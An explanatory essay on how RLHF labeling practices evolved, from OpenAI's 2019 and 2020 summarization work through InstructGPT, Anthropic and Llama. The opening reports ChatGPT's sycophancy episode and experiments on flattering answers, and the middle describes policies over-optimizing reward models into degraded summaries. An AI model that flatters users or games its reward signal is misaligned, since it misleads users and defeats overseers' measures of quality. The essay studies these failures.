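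*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which objected that the new version was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the trial were also more likely to return each day, a measure that had become important to the company. The chief executive said that the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering.

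In 2019, OpenAI researchers noticed the copying when they read the summaries and disagreed with the labelers. Testers noticed something similar in 2025, but OpenAI gave their opinion less weight than the user test results. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good.

Experiments confirm that people rate flattering answers higher. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,604 people either read AI advice about an invented personal conflict or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. Those answers also left them more convinced that they were in the right, and reduced their willingness to repair the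 relationship by 28% for the invented conflicts and 10% for the real ones. A rating collected right after the conversation would reflect people's satisfaction with the answers but not these harmful effects.

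## What did the 2020 team change, and did it work?

Ziegler and colleagues believed that poor data had limited their summarization models and that collecting it online had made it worse. For the 2020 paper, the team collected labels in batches and supervised the labelers closely. People preferred the new models' summaries to those written by the Reddit posters, and the models did not just copy text from the posts. The team also changed the models and the training, so it is harder to tell how much the better labels helped.

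### Batched collection

In batched collection, which the 2019 paper had already outlined, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. The trained policy then generates the outputs for the next batch of comparisons, the team retrains the reward model, and the cycle repeats. This removes the tight deadlines and interlocking software that made online collection hard to manage. But the reward model can become outdated as the policy changes within each round. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 study of dialogue in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation.

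Stiennon and colleagues followed this cycle loosely. They trained four generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far (about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000). They chose which models would write the summaries in each batch without a systematic plan, going by what seemed best at the time. Some summaries came from a shortcut called best-of-N, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept.

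Adding up the paper's list of batches shows that only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and none of the first 42,000 did. The 2020 process was therefore closer to offline collection with some later corrections than to regular alternation between labeling and training.

### Working with the labelers

Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves. They also hired a few people to do the same task and discussed the disagreements with them before writing the instructions. The instructions list six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The 2019 instructions for TL;DR were four short points.

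The team recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers. It paid them by the hour, which weakened the incentive to rush that OpenAI had blamed for the copying.

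The team built a website for the labelers. Before reading a post, they read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss, and it probably also made it harder to judge a summary just by spotting copied sentences. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The website also had space for explanations and concerns, which Scale's system lacked in 2019.

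Each comparison usually went to only one labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed from others. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons too. They answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with individual labelers by video call. They fired the labelers who performed worst.

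Labelers' standards can also drift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, most batches included comparisons between a summary from the supervised model and the reference summary. The share of labelers who preferred each kind stayed constant within noise. This check detects only changes, so it would miss a bad habit that labelers had from the start. The researchers used their own labels to guard against that.

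### Did labelers and researchers agree more?

The raw agreement rates in the two papers are not comparable, because the 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers between two. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. A standard correction is

(rate − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for random choices and 100% for perfect agreement. For labelers and researchers on TL;DR, it gives (0.38 − 0.25)/0.75, or 17%, in 2019 and (0.77 − 0.50)/0.50, or 54%, in 2020.

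| Who agreed on TL;DR | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% | 17% | 77% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 48% | 73% | 46% |
| Two labelers | 46% | 28% | 69% | 37% |

After the correction, agreement between researchers was nearly the same in 2019 and 2020, which suggests the two tasks were about equally difficult. Labelers' agreement with researchers tripled. In 2020 labelers also agreed with researchers more often than with one another, whereas in 2019 they had agreed more often with one another.

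The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers on TL;DR, but the table in its appendix lists 46% as the agreement between labelers. The table's figure for authors and labelers is 38%, plus or minus 5 points. Even using 46%, agreement corrected for chance would have risen from 28% to 54%.

The samples also differ. The 2019 figures come from 100 sets of summaries by untuned GPT-2, while the 2020 figures come from pairs written by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Across the whole 2020 training set, labelers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time, or 46% after correction.

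The 2020 team also left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, while the 2019 labelers always had to choose. Guessing on those ties would have lowered the corrected rate by about five points for every 10% of comparisons that were ties. Ties would have to make up about two thirds of all comparisons to bring the rate from 54% down to 17%, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

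Part of the gain came from keeping only labelers who agreed with the researchers. The rates also show only that labelers had adopted the researchers' idea of a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues consider that acceptable for summaries, but say researchers' labels should probably not be the standard for tasks where people disagree about what is good.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from difficult comparisons. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% after discussing the pairs. Using the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually bought one label per comparison so it could cover more comparisons.

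### The results

Labelers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model did better still, and 45% of its summaries received a perfect overall score of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. The biggest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary included.

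Longer summaries can cover more, and the feedback models had learned to write close to the length limit. The team fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then used it to estimate win rates at equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback models' win rates against the references by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

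The labelers who judged the models again came from the team whose choices had trained those models, an arrangement that had hidden the copying in 2019. This time the researchers checked the final evaluations and agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, as often as labelers agreed with one another. The summaries themselves are also evidence against a return to copying. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. This share was 46% for the larger feedback model and 49% for the supervised model of the same size. At the smaller size, it was 53% for the feedback model and 49% for the supervised model, so human feedback did not consistently increase copying.

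The larger feedback model could also summarize news without any training on it. Its summaries of CNN/DM articles averaged 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised Reddit model. A model of the same size trained on the news summaries averaged 5.40, but its summaries were about 70% longer.

Getting these results took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model, and collecting the labels took thousands of labeler hours and a lot of researcher time. More labels would have helped only slowly. Doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for doubling the model's size.

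The cost also kept the team from having its labelers spend the same number of hours writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The supervised models learned from summaries written by Reddit users instead, so the results show that careful human feedback beats imitating those summaries, but not that it beats imitating equally careful writing.

### Too much optimization still ruined the summaries

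Even with better labels, policies could over-optimize the reward model. The team trained a series of policies against the third-generation reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last, and asked labelers to compare their summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

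The appendix has samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final policies. For a post about someone whose replacement at work watched Netflix all day, the summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer" and ends with a request for help with a "dumbass" policy. Summaries of unrelated posts contain many of the same phrases. Nobody would choose these summaries, but they still convey the rough gist of the posts, unlike the 2019 samples from models trained without any KL penalty.

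The final reward model of the same size agreed with labelers 66% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (69%). A reward model can therefore judge typical text almost as reliably as people do but fail badly on text that a policy has optimized to score well.

The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. ROUGE was a worse optimization target than the reward models, because quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

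### Was it the labelers?

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), published the paper's peer reviews, which include a dispute over the labeler process. One reviewer wrote that close contact with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". The team replied that the usual practice of crowdsourcing labels with little contact was a serious obstacle to using human data, as the 2019 results had shown. It believed its process had mattered but conceded that such methods are hard to test by removing them one at a time and measuring the difference. The reviewer then apologized for a misunderstanding and, without conceding the point about the labeler process, raised the paper's score from 2 to 6, citing the impressive results and the value of the released models and data.

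The team had changed at least five things between the papers, and only one of them got a direct test in 2020.

| Change | 2019 | 2020 | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | Little direct contact | Trained and monitored by researchers | Higher agreement, but no test of the effect on summaries |
| Collection | Mostly online | Batched | None |
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | The larger 2020 model did better |
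| Starting model for the main runs | Untuned GPT-2 | Supervised model | Much less copying in 2019 runs that began from a supervised model |
| Value network | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate networks earned clearly higher reward |

The value network estimates how much reward to expect, and PPO compares each output's reward with that estimate. When the value network shares parameters with the policy, its updates can damage the policy early in training.

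The strongest alternative explanation for the drop in copying is the choice of starting model. In 2019, the policy that began from a supervised model copied only 6% of its sentences on TL;DR, although it had the same labelers and instructions as the copying model. A better starting model could therefore have prevented most of the copying without any change in the labels. But it would not have changed what labelers liked, since they still preferred the 2019 copying model by a wide margin, so the labeler process better explains the rise in agreement.

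Model size alone doesn't explain the 2020 results well, because a smaller model trained on human feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. The arguments for collecting feedback in batches are convenience and quality control. Neither paper includes a test of batches against online collection, which another NeurIPS reviewer asked about.

Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping labels that people had given with low confidence, but the reward model did better with them included. Leaving out workers with lower agreement did not help either. This suggests that noisy labels from people who understand the task are still better than no labels. It doesn't show that training the labelers was unnecessary, since the team had already screened them and fired the weakest.

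In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement, and one was chosen at random. The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced the least accurate. When everyone agrees, one summary is often obviously better, so the reward model may learn only superficial differences.

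However, the reward model trained on high-agreement data tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency much better than the one trained on mixed-agreement data (a correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), while the mixed-agreement model did better on coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor also found that policies trained with the mixed-agreement reward model wrote better summaries, but they measured this only with ROUGE, which had stopped tracking human preference for the best 2020 models.

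### What later developers kept

OpenAI carried much of the labeler process over to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that followed users' written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who had training, detailed instructions and a shared chat room. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for each. OpenAI also rated the answers candidates wrote to delicate requests. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same request at a time, so reading the request once produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

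The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not make labelers more consistent, but the test was meant to select for sensitivity and agreement with researchers.

The AI company Anthropic vetted its workers more lightly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it chose crowdworkers by spot-checking the quality of their writing and how interesting their conversations with the model were. It did not filter them by agreement and mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. Anthropic hoped a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking. Researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, or 26% after correcting for chance,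 although open conversation is a different task from summarizing a post.

The method still produced a capable assistant, which is evidence that RLHF can work without close supervision of labelers. Crowdworkers preferred its answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Anthropic says to treat this result with caution. The workers also often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful but had not expected them to check many facts.

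Collecting comparisons in batches later became routine, at a much larger scale. About once a week for five weeks, Anthropic updated the models its workers talked to. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). As Meta's models improved, the share of pairs that labelers found nearly equal rose sharply. Pairs from better models had also been harder to judge in 2020, when labelers agreed about 60% of the time on pairs from the best feedback model, compared with 71% on pairs from the supervised model of the same size.

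Other teams improved agreement by changing what they asked labelers. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall judgment with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Labelers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall judgment, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. This supports the 2019 paper's suggestion to make labeling tasks less ambiguous. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training safer models, was labeled by 70 full-time workers, who disagreed with the research team about what made an answer harmless. Replacing the overly simple criteria raised agreement by about 15%. The team also tested workers before giving them contracts, discussed their questions almost daily and accepted a batch only if agreement on the inspected part reached 90%.

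More recent disclosures give less detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, reports that Meta dropped pairs of similar answers before training Llama 3's reward model. Llama 4's model card mentions using classifiers based on language models to help select high-quality prompts and responses, a description the survey calls vague.

The 2020 reward models did well on ordinary summaries but still failed under heavy optimization. So if a policy were trained on such a classifier's scores, it would not be enough to check the classifier against human choices on ordinary answers. People would also have to judge what the policy writes after training. The *JudgmentBench* result suggests that rubrics also need to be checked against human judgment.
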